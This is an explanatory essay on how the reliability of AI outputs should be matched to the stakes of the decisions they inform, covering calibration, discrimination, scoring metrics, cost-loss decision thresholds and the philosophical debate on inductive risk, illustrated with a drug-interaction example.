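# Matching the reliability of AI output to the stakes of the decision it informs

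## What it means for an output to be fit for a decision

An AI system's output is fit for a decision when acting on it is better than not acting on it, given how likely it is to be right and how bad a mistake would be. Weather forecasters, physicians and factory inspectors had to act on predictions that sometimes fail long before AI existed, and much of the vocabulary for judging AI output comes from them. Language models, the programs that generate text in systems such as chatbots, also have a wide range of uses, so one model may answer the same question for someone who would lose nothing from a mistake and for someone who could die from it.

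Suppose someone asks a language model whether two drugs are safe to take together, and it answers that they are, with 90% confidence. A student might put that answer in an essay. A pharmacist filling a prescription might read it, then check a reference work before dispensing the drugs. A dispensing machine might use it to release both drugs to a patient without anyone checking.

The answer and its 90% figure are the same in all three cases. If that figure is accurate, about 100 out of 1,000 such answers are wrong. For students, that means about 100 essays with a factual error. The pharmacist catches most of the 100 errors with a look-up she was going to do anyway. The machine gives about 100 patients a combination that may hurt them. So the answer is good enough for the essay, probably good enough for the pharmacist if she really does check, and nowhere near good enough for the machine.

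The three differ in their *stakes*, meaning how much someone loses if a decision rests on a wrong output, compared with what they gain if the output is right. Rudner (1953) argued in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* that no evidence makes a scientific hypothesis certain, so anyone who accepts one has to decide that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it must be depends on the consequences of a mistake. In his example, we need far more certainty that a drug doesn't contain a lethal amount of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles isn't defective.

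Nobody can work out the stakes separately for every answer, so it helps to sort decisions into *decision classes*, groups in which errors do similar harm and one level of reliability is enough. A decision's class depends on how the output is used, so the essay, the prescription and the machine belong in three different classes even though they all concern the same two drugs. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) sort mainly by autonomy in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*. They argue that an AI agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but still be unacceptable when no human reviews its work. That distinction fits the pharmacist and the machine well. But the stakes depend on more than autonomy, since a program that picks background music unattended can fail often without doing much harm.

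### Confidence, calibration and discrimination

*Confidence* is a number or phrase that a system gives for the probability that its output is right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) lists as sources the probabilities that a model assigns to each fragment of text as it generates it, a figure that the model writes out on request ("I am 80% sure"), and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. A developer can also train a separate small predictor to score the answers, as Alves and Vermeersch (2026) do in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*. These signals can differ for the same answer, so "90%" means little unless the reader knows which signal it is. The fragment probabilities are especially easy to misread. Each is the chance of one fragment given the fragments before it, and Alves and Vermeersch note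 that no quantity from the generation process is the probability that the whole answer is correct.

*Calibration* is agreement between stated confidence and actual frequency. If a system is calibrated, 80% of the answers it gives with 80% confidence are right. Calibration is a property of a set of answers, not of any single one. In *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability*, a survey of the theory, Gopalan and Hu (2025) point out that one calibrated forecaster may put the chance of rain tomorrow at 60% and another at 30%, because the two group days differently. In the same way, two calibrated systems could attach different figures to the same pair of drugs. The 90% is how often the system is right across all the answers it gives with that confidence, not a measure of the drugs' chemistry.

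*Discrimination* is how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, regardless of how high or low the confidence is overall. It is easy to confuse with calibration. Suppose three systems give the same answers to ten questions about drug pairs, and nine are right. The systems differ only in the confidence they attach to each answer.

| Question | Answer | System A | System B | System C |
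|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 2 | right | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 3 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 4 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 5 | right | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 6 | right | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 7 | **wrong** | 90% | 30% | 80% |
| 8 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |
| 9 | right | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| 10 | right | 90% | 70% | 100% |

System A is perfectly calibrated on these ten answers, since it gives each one 90% and nine are right. But it has no discrimination, because the wrong answer gets the same figure as the right ones. System B is badly calibrated, since every answer at 70% is right and the only one at 30% is wrong, but it discriminates perfectly because the wrong answer has the lowest figure. System C is calibrated, since all five answers at 100% are right and so are four of the five at 80%. It discriminates somewhat, but the error has the same figure as four right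 answers.

If the dispensing machine releases drugs only when confidence is at least 95%, and otherwise calls the pharmacist, it calls her for all ten prescriptions under System A or B. Under System C, it releases five prescriptions, all safe, and she finds the mistake among the other five. With a threshold of 50%, the machine releases all ten prescriptions under A and C, including the mistake, while under B it releases the nine safe ones and stops the dangerous one. System B is therefore the best of the three, but only for users who have learned what its confidence figures really mean, and it is useless if they take those figures at face value.

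System B is also the easier one to repair. Given enough marked answers, an engineer can relabel 70% as something near 100% and 30% as something near zero. No relabelling can help System A, because every answer enters with the same number and leaves with the same number. Alves and Vermeersch state the general rule: a correction that keeps the order of the scores can fix miscalibration after the fact, but cannot supply discrimination that is missing. (Ten answers are enough to show the arithmetic and far too few to establish any of this about a real system. The "100%" of System C rests on five cases.)

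Calling the pharmacist is a form of *abstention*, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, argue for a third option, which is to answer with an honest expression of doubt. They add that a system that hedges everything equally conveys nothing. System A has the same problem, but with numbers instead of words. A well-placed hedge helps the student and the pharmacist, who can read it, but not the machine, which can only release the drugs or withhold them.

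The reason for a model's uncertainty also matters. The model may lack relevant facts about the drugs, or the question may leave out the dose and the patient's age. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense recommend looking up information or training the model further when knowledge is missing, and abstaining when the question is ambiguous. The pharmacist has the dose in front of her, so a request for it would often be better than either approach.

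### Three ways to put a number on it

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into groups by confidence and measures the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of right answers. The score is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, and zero is perfect.

The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between a system's confidence in each answer, expressed as a number from 0 to 1, and the outcome, which is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. Statisticians call it a proper scoring rule because a system gets its best expected score only by reporting the true probability that its answer is right.

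*AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer carries higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) compares it to betting that the right answer has the higher confidence, where 0.5 is a coin flip and 1 means you win every time.

| | System A | System B | System C |
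|---|---|---|---|
| ECE (lower is better) | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| AUROC (higher is better) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.78 |

Systems A and B have opposite faults but the same Brier score, because the score combines several things. The meteorologist Allan Murphy separated them in 1973. The score equals the calibration error (in squared form), minus a term for discrimination, called resolution, plus a term that depends only on how often the answers are right. That last term is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 for all three systems. For System A, the other two terms are both zero. System B adds 0.09 for its misleading figures and subtracts 0.09 for sorting the answers so well. System C has no calibration error and subtracts 0.01 for resolution. The Brier score alone does not show how much each term contributed.

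ECE can also jump when a system's confidence barely changes, as an example adapted from Gopalan and Hu shows. If a system gives 50% confidence to two answers, one right and one wrong, its ECE is zero. If it instead gives the right answer 50.1% and the wrong one 49.9%, and each figure is counted as its own group, the ECE rises to 0.499, although no user could care about the change. Wider groups can hide the jump, but then the result depends on where their boundaries fall.

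Researchers disagree about whether to prioritize calibration or discrimination. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider AUROC less useful for deployment because it doesn't measure whether confidence scores match actual accuracy. Yona and colleagues want evaluators to put discrimination first because it determines how many good answers a system must withhold to avoid giving bad ones. The right priority seems to depend largely on who uses the score. A company that can collect graded answers and use them to recalibrate the scores should mostly want discrimination. A pharmacist who sees "90%" on a screen can't recalibrate it, so a score that misstates the odds is hazardous for her even if it ranks answers well.

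All three scores also depend on the set of cases used to measure them. Gopalan and Hu define calibration with respect to a particular distribution of cases. A *distribution shift* is a difference between the cases a system was tested on and the cases it is used for. If the developer of the drug model tested it on common medicines for adults, its scores may no longer hold when a children's hospital asks about rare medicines in small doses.

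### Three questions, and who can answer them

The word "reliable" tends to cover three separate questions: how reliable the output is, how reliable it must be for the decision, and who gets to know. Similar questions are confused in medicine. *A Critical Methodological Review of Clinical Scores*, which examines tools for diagnosing appendicitis in children, separates three: whether a predicted probability matches the observed frequency, whether acting on the model does more good than harm, and which cut-off to choose and how that choice affects patients.

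A model can attach a confidence to an answer, but someone has to mark many answers right or wrong to find out how often answers given with that confidence are correct. The developer, who builds the model, can do this on test questions. The deployer, who puts it to work (here the pharmacy chain, or the firm that runs the dispensing machine), can do it on the questions its own customers ask, which is better evidence for its purposes. A user such as the pharmacist is in a weaker position. She can look up whether this pair of drugs is safe, but that one check tells her almost nothing about the system's other answers at 90% confidence.

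How reliable an answer must be depends on the consequences of the decision, which testing the model can't reveal. If the penalty ratio λ is the loss from a wrong answer divided by the gain from a right one, the answer's probability of being right must be at least λ/(1+λ). The pharmacist can estimate λ fairly well because she can see the patient and knows whether she will check the answer. The machine has no user to ask when it acts, so its deployer has to set λ beforehand. The developer is further from the decision and can mostly describe the intended uses only in general terms. The model has only the request to go on, and the student, the pharmacist and the machine may all send the same words.

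An output can be accurate without being useful for a decision. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research, a group of weather researchers, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season. Such a forecast is almost always correct, but it helps almost nobody make a decision.

Replying to Rudner, Jeffrey (1956) argued in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* for giving these questions to different people. His example was the hypothesis that a batch of vaccine is free from active polio virus. The evidence might justify vaccinating pet monkeys but not children, and the hypothesis doesn't specify who will receive the vaccine. A scientist who accepts or rejects it once and for all must therefore fail either the physician or the veterinarian. Applying the strictest standard to everyone doesn't solve the problem, because that standard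 is too strict for those with less at risk. Jeffrey proposed that the scientist either supply a single probability and let each of them decide, or make a separate decision for each use. On this view, a developer that tunes a model to answer only when it is nearly certain may satisfy the owner of the dispensing machine, but it withholds a lot of help that would be good enough for the student.

Rudner had anticipated the move. He argued that stating a probability of 90% already means accepting the hypothesis that the probability is 90%. Jeffrey considered this one of the most serious difficulties for his own view, though he denied that it rescued Rudner's. A developer that announces "our 90% answers are right 90% of the time" faces the same difficulty, because it has had to decide how many test questions were enough, and a mistake about that can also hurt someone. So the division of labour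 is never perfectly clean, but it still seems mostly right. Anyone with enough marked answers can check a claim about calibration, but deciding how many delayed prescriptions are acceptable to prevent one poisoning takes a value judgment that no number of marked answers can replace.

Who learns how reliable an output is depends mostly on the people between the model and the decision. The developer chooses whether to publish its test results and whether the model gives a confidence figure. The deployer chooses whether the pharmacist's screen shows the 90% and whether the machine's software reads it. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense observe that users and downstream programs normally see only the generated text, not the probabilities inside the model. Users also choose what to pass on, and if the student copies the answer without the figure, the teacher reads a flat statement that the two drugs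 are safe. Whoever sets the machine's cut-off also needs to learn the stakes from the person who knows the patient, and a deployer that never asks the pharmacist how much harm a mistake would do has to guess.

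## How the cost of error sets the confidence a decision needs

Whoever sets the dispensing machine's cut-off has to turn a judgment about harm into a number. Let r be the gain from acting on a right answer, p the loss from acting on a wrong one, and a the value of abstaining, which is negative if abstaining does harm. If an answer has probability c of being right, acting on it brings r in a share c of cases and costs p in the rest, so the average result is cr − (1 − c)p. Abstaining brings a. Acting is therefore worthwhile when

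cr − (1 − c)p ≥ a.

Collecting the terms with c in them gives c(r + p) ≥ p + a, and dividing by r + p gives the *decision threshold*:

c ≥ (p + a)/(r + p).

If a right answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and abstaining is worth 0, then answering is worthwhile only when the probability of being right exceeds λ/(1+λ). *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses this scoring to test whether language models abstain when the penalty for a mistake is high.

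The first three rows below are scoring rules that *Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (Wu, Tam and colleagues, 2025) used for models taking multiple-choice tests. The fourth row changes the value of abstaining, which the paper keeps at zero.

| Gain if right | Loss if wrong | Value of abstaining | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 1/9 = 0.11 |
| 1 | 4 | 0 | 4/5 = 0.80 |
| 1 | 8 | 0 | 8/9 = 0.89 |
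| 1 | 8 | −0.5 | 7.5/9 = 0.83 |

The questions have four options, so a blind guess is right 25% of the time. That is above the threshold in the first row, so abstaining never makes sense under that rule. (Blind guessing breaks even when a right answer gains 3 and a wrong answer loses 1, which sets the threshold at exactly 25%.) In the third row, a model that is 85% sure should decline to answer, even though it is probably right.

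In the fourth row, 85% is enough because abstaining has a negative value. Compared with abstaining, a right answer is 1.5 better and a wrong one 7.5 worse, so the penalty ratio drops from 8 to 5. Abstaining can instead have a positive value. If the pharmacist finds the right answer a few minutes later and the patient still gets half the benefit, a is 0.5 and the threshold rises to 8.5/9, or 0.94. A deployer that considers only how bad a mistake would be, and not what happens when the AI abstains, can therefore set the threshold too high or too low.

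Small errors in the confidence threshold often do little harm. Wang and colleagues show that the expected loss from choosing wrongly whether to act is (1 + λ) times the distance between the confidence and the threshold. With λ at 8, acting on an answer at 88% confidence loses an average of 0.08, while acting on one at 50% loses 3.5. But the multiplier grows with the stakes. With λ at 99, the threshold is 99%, and acting at 98% loses an average of 1, as much as a right answer gains.

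### The cost-loss model

Weather forecasters call this rule the cost-loss model. Suppose a fruit grower can pay $1,000 to protect her orchard from frost that would otherwise destroy a $20,000 crop. Doing nothing costs her, on average, $20,000 times the chance of frost, so she should protect the orchard whenever that chance is above 1,000/20,000, or 5%. In general, protection is worth paying for when the probability of bad weather is above C/L, the cost of protection divided by the loss it prevents.

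To turn this into the earlier formula, treat "no frost tonight" as the output and leaving the trees unprotected as acting on it. If the forecast is right, she saves $1,000 compared with protecting them. If it is wrong, she is $19,000 worse off. The penalty ratio is 19 and the threshold is 95%, which is the same as tolerating a 5% chance of frost. A neighbor with the same costs of protection and a $4,000 crop needs only 75% confidence. A forecast of 90% is therefore good enough for him and not for her, although both are looking at the same sky. (The simple model assumes that protection always works. If it saves only part of the crop, L is the part it saves.)

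### Where the formula strains

The formula compares averages, which are most convincing when people can make up a loss later. Jeffrey gives the example of someone who thinks there is an 80% chance that the ice on a lake is thick enough for skating. For a person of moderate means, an even bet of $1 on the ice is good, but an even bet of $1,000 is not. The ratio of dollars lost to dollars won is the same in both bets, but losing $1,000 hurts more than winning $1,000 helps, so p has to be based on harm rather than money.

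That correction doesn't settle what to do about death. Someone who believes that no convenience can offset a death will set p so high that the threshold is practically 1 and the machine never releases anything. But patients can also die because they didn't get a drug, so refusing isn't automatically the safe choice. Irreversibility does support giving credit to delay when delay is harmless. A pharmacist who holds back a drug can still hand it over an hour later, but she can't recall it once the patient has swallowed it. That advantage should be counted in a, which raises the threshold.

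The statistician Abraham Wald proposed a more cautious rule for when nobody can assign probabilities to the hypotheses, which is to choose the option whose worst result is least bad. If a wrong answer is worse than no answer, a machine following this rule always abstains, however good its record. Jeffrey thought the rule was generally an unhelpful extreme, but he conceded that maximum caution is sometimes right and that nobody had an account of when. The lack of an account still seems serious for irreversible harms, where a deployer has to give reasons for or against maximum caution.

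Another difficulty is that the person who sets the threshold may not be the one harmed by errors. Karaca (2021), in *Values and inductive risk in machine learning modelling*, discusses a bank that uses a model to sort loan applicants. It costs the bank money to turn away a customer who would have repaid or to lend to someone who defaults, and the bank sets the ratio of these costs according to how it weighs risk-taking against security. Suppose a good loan earns the bank 1 and a default costs it 4, so that it lends when repayment is at least 80% likely. If a good loan is worth another 1 to the borrower, and a default does the borrower no further harm, counting everyone's interests gives r = 2 and a threshold of 67%. The bank refuses every applicant whose chance of repaying is between 67% and 80%, and on this reckoning those refusals do more harm than good. Both thresholds are calculated correctly,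 so the choice between them depends on whose interests should count.

Often nobody can put a number on how bad the errors would be. Jeffrey thought numerical values for outcomes were even harder to justify than probabilities, but he pointed out that only their ratios matter and a rough range may do. If the people responsible agree that λ is between 4 and 8, an answer with 95% confidence passes and one with 70% fails for any λ in that range. Their disagreement matters only for answers between 80% and 89%. Disagreements about grave harms can be much wider. If λ could be anywhere from 10 to 1,000, the threshold could be anywhere from 91% to 99.9%, and most of the interesting cases depend on how bad people judge the harm to be.

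The formula also handles one decision at a time, which can hide the danger of many decisions failing together. Suppose the machine makes 1,000 releases at 90% confidence and the penalty ratio is 8, so each release just clears the 89% threshold. If the errors are unrelated, there will be about 100 of them and almost never more than 130. If they all depend on a single fact about one common drug, there may be a 90% chance of no errors and a 10% chance of 1,000. The average is 100 in both cases, but a hospital that can treat 100 poisoned patients may run out of antidote with 1,000. If each error then does 20 units of harm instead of 8, the threshold for the whole batch rises to 20/21, or 95%, and none of the releases should have gone ahead at 90% confidence. This matters especially for AI because many copies of one model can make the same mistake on the same day, whereas pharmacists tend to make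 different ones. The remedy is to apply the formula to the policy of releasing the whole batch, using the loss that would follow if every release were wrong.

### How other evidence changes the requirement

The threshold applies to the decision, and the output is usually only part of the evidence for it. Bayes' rule gives the amount of support the output adds, and is easiest to use with odds, where 80% is 4 to 1. The odds that an output is true equal the odds before seeing it, multiplied by how many times more often the system gives that output when it is true than when it is false. In odds, the threshold λ/(1+λ) is λ to 1.

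Suppose the harm of releasing a dangerous pair of drugs is 99 times the benefit of releasing a safe pair, and that 80% of the pairs a pharmacy asks about are safe. Releasing a pair is then justified only if the odds that it is safe are at least 99 to 1. The odds start at 4 to 1, so an output of "safe" must multiply them by at least 24.75. A system that calls 99% of safe pairs safe, and wrongly calls 4% of dangerous pairs safe, just meets this requirement (0.99/0.04 = 24.75).

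Now suppose the pharmacist has also checked a reference work that lists the pair as safe, and that safe pairs get this listing ten times as often as dangerous ones. The odds that the pair is safe are already 40 to 1 before she reads the system's output, so the output only has to multiply them by about 2.5. A system that wrongly passes 40% of dangerous pairs would be accurate enough. With the reference work, she can therefore use a system with ten times the miss rate for the same prescription and still reach the same final level of certainty.

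The calculation is valid only if the two sources make mistakes independently. If the model learned its pharmacology from that reference work, its agreement adds much less evidence than the multiplication suggests, and in the worst case none. A 90% confidence calibrated on the pharmacy's own cases already reflects the fact that most pairs are safe, so multiplying it by the starting odds would count that fact twice.

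### Who should choose the threshold

Testing cannot supply r, p and a. Philosophers of science have argued since the 1950s about whether the person who produces a conclusion should also supply the values behind it. They call the underlying problem *inductive risk*, Carl Hempel's term for the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis.

Statistical tests make visible the judgment that Rudner described in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*. A researcher who uses the 5% level accepts a one-in-twenty risk of finding an effect where there is none, and only custom favors 5% over 1%. Rudner wondered what probability the Manhattan Project's scientists had demanded for the hypothesis that the first atomic bomb would not start an uncontrollable chain reaction, and whether anyone had put the question to them that way. He wanted scientists to become precise about these judgments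 instead of making them by habit. (Courts do something similar when they ask for more certainty before a criminal conviction than before an award of damages.)

Jeffrey's case for reporting only a probability is stronger for more general conclusions. Someone testing ball bearings for roller skates can guess how serious a mistake would be. A scientific law informs so many different decisions that the seriousness of wrongly accepting it varies from one to the next. An answer from a general-purpose language model is more like the law, since it too can inform many different decisions. Jeffrey admitted that his proposal needed a satisfactory theory of how evidence determines the probabilities of hypotheses, and that physics textbooks print Maxwell's equations without a probability.

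The most damaging reply came from Douglas (2000), who argued in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* that scientists make value judgments long before they have a probability to report. One of her examples is a study of dioxin, an industrial pollutant, published by Dow Chemical toxicologists in 1978. They dosed rats for two years and looked for tumors on slides of the females' livers. A pathologist reread the slides for the US Environmental Protection Agency in 1980, and seven more did so for the paper industry in 1990. The three readings produced different tumor counts, and the seven pathologists settled their disagreements by majority vote.

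A pathologist who calls every borderline slide harmless raises few false alarms but misses some cancers. The chemical then looks safer to regulators than it is, and the public bears the risk. If the pathologist calls every borderline slide cancerous, industry pays for rules it may not need. Hiding the doses from the pathologists would help if borderline slides were equally common in every group, but most came from heavily dosed rats, whose livers showed other damage that revealed the dose. A regulator who receives only the final probability can't correct for the pathologist's choices without knowing which slides were in doubt.

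People who mark an AI system's test answers face the same problem. If a system gives 1,000 answers about drug pairs, 870 might be clearly right, 80 clearly wrong and 50 of the "safe with some caution" kind. A lenient marker would report 92% accuracy and a strict one 87%. With a penalty ratio of 8 the threshold is 89%, so the system would go into service only if the marker were lenient. Jeffrey's side has a decent answer, which is to report both figures so that the deployer can see the gap. This solves most of the problem, though someone still has to decide which answers count as borderline.

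Philosophers haven't settled whether inductive risk forces scientists to make value judgments. Dressel, in *Inductive risk*, argues that it doesn't force them on an idealized scientist who reasons perfectly with probabilities. Steele, in *The scientist qua policy advisor makes value judgments*, thinks that real advisers can't avoid them, partly because of the form in which they have to communicate their results. Both claims can be true, and developers are in the position of Steele's advisers. If a screen has room only for "safe" or "check first", somebody has to choose the cut-off between them.

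Two other papers question whether individual researchers should set the threshold by applying social values. Uygun Tunc and Tunc (2025), in *Inductive Risks and Evidential Thresholds*, argue that thresholds based on social values are as open to the charge of arbitrariness as thresholds based on evidence alone. *A (Consequence-Oriented) critique of the argument from inductive risk* argues that concern for society is a reason not to have working scientists weigh social consequences themselves. An engineer's private guess about λ, applied to millions of strangers, seems a good example of this concern.

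### A probability or a verdict

Johnson applies Rudner's side of the dispute to machine learning in *Are Algorithms Value-Free?*. In her example, as Sterkenburg recounts it in *Values in Machine Learning*, we would accept more errors from a program that recognizes human shapes if it switches on an office light than if it steers a car around pedestrians. Sterkenburg thinks some broader arguments that algorithms must contain values are too hasty, because engineers often choose a design simply for its accuracy. He doesn't dispute the argument from inductive risk, which he says philosophers generally consider the strongest.

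Karaca shows how social values enter a model through cost-sensitive training, in which the developer assigns a penalty to each kind of error and the training procedure adjusts the model to minimize the total penalty. Two banks with the same records but different penalty ratios end up with different models. For cancer detection, developers penalize a missed cancer much more than a false alarm. If they weighted all errors equally, and 10 patients in 1,000 had cancer, a model that cleared everybody would be 99% accurate but miss all 10 cancers. Karaca concludes that Jeffrey's division of labor fails while a developer is building such a model, but he keeps part of it for testing. He argues that comparing predictions with known outcomes doesn't involve social values, although judging whether the fit is good enough for a particular use does.

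Jeffrey's view implies that an AI system should report a calibrated probability and each user should apply their own threshold. If Rudner and Douglas are right, its developers are making value judgments anyway, so they should make them deliberately, for a known use, and disclose them. A verdict tuned to one use is convenient but discards information. Suppose a system gives an answer only when it is more than 89% likely to be right. Someone who needs 80% can act on any answer it gives, but when it gives none, he can't tell whether the withheld answer met his threshold, since it might have been 85% likely to be right. Someone who needs 99% can't rely on an answer without further evidence.

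A probability is usually a better output than a verdict for a general-purpose model, because its developer can't know λ for the student, the pharmacist and the dispensing machine at once. The pharmacist must still be able to trust that probability, and Sullivan (2022), in *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models*, argues that a greater risk from error calls for stricter validation of a model. The dispensing machine needs a verdict, since nobody is there to read a probability. Its deployer should choose the cut-off and publish the penalty ratio behind it, so that a hospital with frailer patients can see that the cut-off for "safe" was set for different patients.

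## What a confidence score is worth to people with different decisions

The pharmacist can compare the "90%" on her screen with her own threshold only if answers marked 90% are right about 90% of the time. That depends partly on how the developer produced the figure. The four common methods give misleading figures on different questions.

The method that takes the least extra computation multiplies the probabilities of the answer's text fragments, which the model computes anyway. The product is only the probability of that exact text, so long answers get low scores. If each of 30 fragments has a probability of 98%, the product is only 55%. Answers that have several good phrasings also get low scores. A model that is equally likely to write "safe together" and "no known interaction" can't give either phrase more than 50%, even if it never gives any other answer. Rabanser and colleagues add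 that the interfaces for models like GPT-4 and Claude don't expose these probabilities to customers.

Asking a model how sure it is takes one short extra request. In their study of AI agents, Rabanser and colleagues gave each agent the full record of its work after it finished a task and asked it to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. They told it to consider whether it had run into errors, how clear the task was and how reliable its tools were. The weakness of this method is that the same model does the work and the rating, so if it has learned a wrong fact about a drug, that fact affects both.

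A developer can also ask the same question ten times, with some randomness in the wording, and count how many answers agree. This avoids the problem of phrasing, as long as someone (usually another model) can judge which answers mean the same thing. It costs ten times as much, and it measures consistency, not accuracy, since a model that has learned the wrong dose may repeat it all ten times. It's also awkward for agents that take actions. An airline's agent can't refund the same ticket ten times, so the repeats have to run in a simulation.

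A separately trained predictor learns from answers that people have marked right or wrong. It can catch mistakes in answers that show no sign of uncertainty, for example if the model is usually wrong about doses for children. But marking answers takes work, which the developer has to repeat when the model changes. The predictor may also fail on cases unlike the ones it learned from.

Rabanser and colleagues argue that asking the model for a confidence score is the only method available to people who use frontier models through standard interfaces. That seems too strong, because these people can also send the same question ten times and compare the answers. But asking for a score is easiest, so most of them would probably do that.

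### The same error at different stakes

Suppose a system gives a group of answers 90% confidence, and 80% of them are right. Its expected calibration error on these answers is 0.10 for every user, but how much that error matters depends on the user's penalty ratio, λ. In this table, a right answer gains 1, a wrong answer loses λ, and abstaining is worth 0.

| λ | Threshold | Choice at "90%" | Average result the user expects | Average result the user gets | Loss from the wrong choice |
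|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | act | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 4 | 80% | act | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 83% | act | 0.4 | −0.2 | 0.2 |
| 8 | 89% | act | 0.1 | −0.8 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 95% | abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The user at λ = 1 would act at either 80% or 90%, so the error doesn't change her decision. The user at λ = 20 would abstain at either. The error does harm only when the user's threshold lies between 80% and 90%, which means λ is between 4 and 9. At λ = 8, the user acts and loses 0.8 per case on average, whereas abstaining would have lost nothing.

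If the system instead says 80% and is right 90% of the time, the calibration error is still 0.10. The user at λ = 8 abstains and misses an average gain of 0.1, which is much less than he would lose from overconfidence. The user at λ = 5 also abstains, but she misses an average gain of 0.4, which is more than the 0.2 she would lose from overconfidence. A single calibration figure can't distinguish these cases because it leaves out both the direction of the error and its position relative to the threshold.

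### Calibration for a chosen set of decisions

Zhao, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, describe a company that sells skin disease predictions to many hospitals. The hospitals offer different treatments and suffer different losses from mistakes, and the company knows little about these differences. The paper proposes that the company choose a set of loss functions (measures of how bad each action is under each outcome), make its predictions trustworthy for that set, and advertise the set. A hospital can then check whether its own loss function is included.

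They call the property *decision calibration*. Let p̂ be the prediction, δ a rule for choosing an action from it, and ℓ the loss. Y is the true outcome, and Ŷ is an imaginary outcome drawn at random using the predicted probabilities. The predictions are decision calibrated for a set of loss functions if

average of ℓ(Ŷ, δ(p̂)) = average of ℓ(Y, δ(p̂))

for every loss function in the set, and for every rule that would be the best one for some loss function in the set if the predictions were true. A hospital can work out the left side in advance. The right side is the loss it will really suffer.

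Two guarantees follow. The first is that users know their average loss beforehand, which matters because a hospital may never learn what happened to some of its patients. In the table, even the user at λ = 1 lacks this guarantee, since she expects an average loss of 0.8 and gets 0.6. The second is that no user in the set would do better by using another's decision rule. The user at λ = 8 lacks this guarantee too, because he could lower his average loss by 0.8 by copying the user at λ = 20, who abstains.

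Zhao and colleagues prove that ordinary calibration of the system's confidence in its top answer is decision calibration for one small set of loss functions. The set contains exactly those that assign a loss of 0 to a right answer, 1 to any wrong answer, and a fixed amount between 0 and 1 to "I don't know". Every row of the table fits this pattern after rescaling. With λ at 8, the loss for "I don't know" is one ninth of the loss for an error.

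The dispensing machine doesn't fit, because wrongly calling a pair of drugs safe is much worse than wrongly calling it dangerous. Suppose the system gives 90% confidence to equal numbers of "safe" and "dangerous" answers. If 80% of the "safe" answers and all the "dangerous" ones are right, the system is perfectly calibrated at 90%. But the machine releases drugs only on "safe" answers, so with λ at 8 it loses an average of 0.8 per release. Its deployer needs the system to be calibrated separately for "safe" and "dangerous" answers, which is a stronger condition.

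The strongest condition protects users with any loss function. It requires that, among all patients who get the same full list of disease probabilities, each disease occurs as often as the list predicts. The data this takes can grow exponentially with the number of diseases. Even if a service only marked each of 20 diseases as likely or unlikely, there would be more than a million possible lists, and each would need its own group of patients. The main result of Zhao and colleagues is that when users choose among a limited number of actions, the data needed grows only polynomially with the numbers of actions and diseases. Their algorithm adjusts the outputs of an existing predictor. On images of skin lesions and on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, it led to better decisions than existing recalibration methods.

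Both guarantees apply to averages over a population, not to individual patients. They also cover only rules that use the prediction alone, so they don't apply to a doctor who combines it with the patient's family history or a pharmacist who checks a reference work before deciding. This is a serious gap because people with other evidence most want a probability instead of a verdict.

### The worst loss over all decisions

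A developer that can't guess who its users are may want one number that covers them all. Hu and Wu (2024), in *Calibration Error for Decision Making*, offer one for binary outcomes, such as right or wrong. For a given decision, they calculate how much better a user would do if each stated probability were replaced by how often the outcome actually occurs when that probability is given. Their *calibration decision loss* is the largest such improvement over all decisions whose payoffs lie between 0 and 1. It is zero only when the predictions are perfectly calibrated.

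In one example, a forecaster gives a 40% chance of rain on half the days and 60% on the rest, while the true frequencies are 20% and 80%. The expected calibration error is 0.2. Someone who takes an umbrella when the chance is at least 50% loses nothing, because the correct figures would lead to the same choices. But someone more cautious, who takes one at 30%, carries it on all the 40% days, when the true 20% risk is too low to justify it. The calibration decision loss is the loss to the worst-off user, so it is above zero here.

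Hu and Wu prove that this loss is at least the square of the expected calibration error and at most twice that error. For the umbrella forecasts, the loss is therefore between 0.04 and 0.4. If a developer publishes only the calibration error, the possible harm still spans a wide range.

Hu and Wu limit payoffs to put all decisions on one scale, so the real loss grows in proportion to the stakes. If a wrong answer loses 999 and a right one gains 1, the payoffs span 1,000 units. A calibration decision loss of 0.01, which looks excellent, then allows an average loss of up to 10 per case, ten times what a right answer gains. The number applies to every user, but those with the most at risk need to multiply it by their own stakes to see how much they could lose.

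Checking any of these guarantees requires marked answers, and some require many more than others. If a system can give any figure, such as 90.13%, most figures come up once or never, and no finite test can establish how often answers at exactly 90.13% are right. A user with a fixed cut-off has an easier task because she only needs the average result of acting on every answer above it. Suppose her λ is 8 and she marks 400 answers above her cut-off. If 80% are right, her average is −0.8 with a standard error (the typical size of a chance deviation) of about 0.18, so acting on them is clearly worse than abstaining. If 90% are right, her average is +0.1 with a standard error of 0.14, and she can't tell whether acting is better than abstaining. She would need about 3,000 answers to reduce the standard error to 0.05, half of that gain.

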